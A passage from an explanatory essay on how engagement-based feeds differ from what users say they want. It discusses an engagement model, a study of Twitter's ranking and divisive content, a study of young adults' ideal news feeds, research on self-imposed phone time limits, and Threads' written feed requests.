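| 80% | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 95% | 19 | 24 | −9 |

As the app becomes harder to put down, her engagement rises and she benefits less. In the last row she would be better off without the app, and if she realises this and deletes it, her engagement falls from 24 clips to none. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model also produces sudden departures after a steady rise in engagement.

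More engagement can also mean that she is better off. If the company found ten clips that she valued instead of five, and p was 80 per cent, she would watch 14 clips and gain 16. She also watched 14 clips in the third row, but gained only 1, so a company that counted only clips couldn't tell the two evenings apart. It might learn more from whether she comes back after a few days away, because returning is more likely to be a considered choice.

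The model treats the reflective system's values as the user's real ones. This fits people who regret their time online, but the model assumes premise 5 without testing it.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said about the tweets it selected. They recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

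These are some of the differences between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

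Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. What users said about political tweets therefore conflicted with their behaviour, though they slightly favoured the algorithm for tweets overall. The evidence for this conflict is indirect, because Milli and colleagues compared users' statements with Twitter's predictions of their behaviour and didn't observe which of these tweets each person would have engaged with.

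The researchers then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by her own answers and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by her political opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on her opponents were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preferences might therefore leave people with fewer opposing views and about as many attacks on the other side.

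Users may still have reported accurately what they wanted. Someone may sincerely enjoy seeing her opponents insulted, even on reflection. The drawback is to other people and public debate, so even a perfect record of each user's values wouldn't remove it. Milli and colleagues tried favoring tweets without hostility towards opponents when a user had rated several tweets equally. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more of their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which the engagement ranking had selected. A company with a larger supply might find civil tweets from opponents that users would welcome.

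### Designing a feed for someone else

A small study of young adults seems to contradict the finding about opposing views. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The participants gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but hadn't engaged with the reliable sources any more.

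In interviews, 20 of the participants arranged a feed for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Most put accurate and varied posts first, and these feeds contained about as many opposing views as a feed ranked by popularity. Kim and colleagues suggest that ranking by stated preferences doesn't necessarily create echo chambers.

But the participants were saying what somebody else ought to see, not what they wanted to see themselves. Someone can think a young conservative should read liberal news and still skip the other side's posts in her own feed. By Ajzen and Fishbein's standard, the two studies measured different things, so both results could be right. The popularity ranking also reflected other Facebook users' engagement, not the participants' own.

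The study also doesn't show how common conflicts between statements and choices are, because the researchers deliberately left out people who showed none. They counted someone as showing a conflict if she engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of post no more than one coin. But splitting ten coins equally among eight posts would give each 1.25, so giving one coin hardly shows a wish to avoid something. People may also not know how to act on their stated values. In the interviews, two participants wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, and they chose much the same attention-grabbing posts as the popularity ranking.

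### Limits and written instructions

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied how about 2,000 Americans used social media, web browsers and YouTube on their phones. Some participants could set themselves daily time limits, which they could change only from the next day. They had no financial reason to set any, but their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. The researchers paid other participants to cut down, and those participants' use stayed lower for weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that habit explains part of what people do.

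The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. To get that figure, they had to treat what people want in advance as the standard, as the economists who set β to 1 do. Even so, the estimate implies that people with perfect self-control would keep more than two-thirds of their use. If a user said "I should spend less time on my phone" and an assistant treated all her time online as a mistake, it would take away much that she wanted.

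Some companies now let users describe in words what they want to see. In 2026, Threads, a social network owned by Meta, introduced a feature called Dear Algo. A user writes a public post asking for more or less of some subject, and her feed changes for three days. Such a request is more specific than "I want better news," which should make it a better guide to her preferences. But because the post is public, she may ask for what she wants others to think she reads. She may also find it hard to describe what she wants, as people did when they wrote prompts for an agent choosing lotteries.

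The company must decide what to do when she asks for less politics and then spends the evening reading political posts. It could ask her the next day whether the request still stands, which would help to tell a lapse from a change of mind. The time of a request also matters. If the gamer asks for more tournament clips at one in the morning, a lock she set on Sunday afternoon is probably a better guide to whether she wants to be awake, even though the lock was a choice and the request is a statement.
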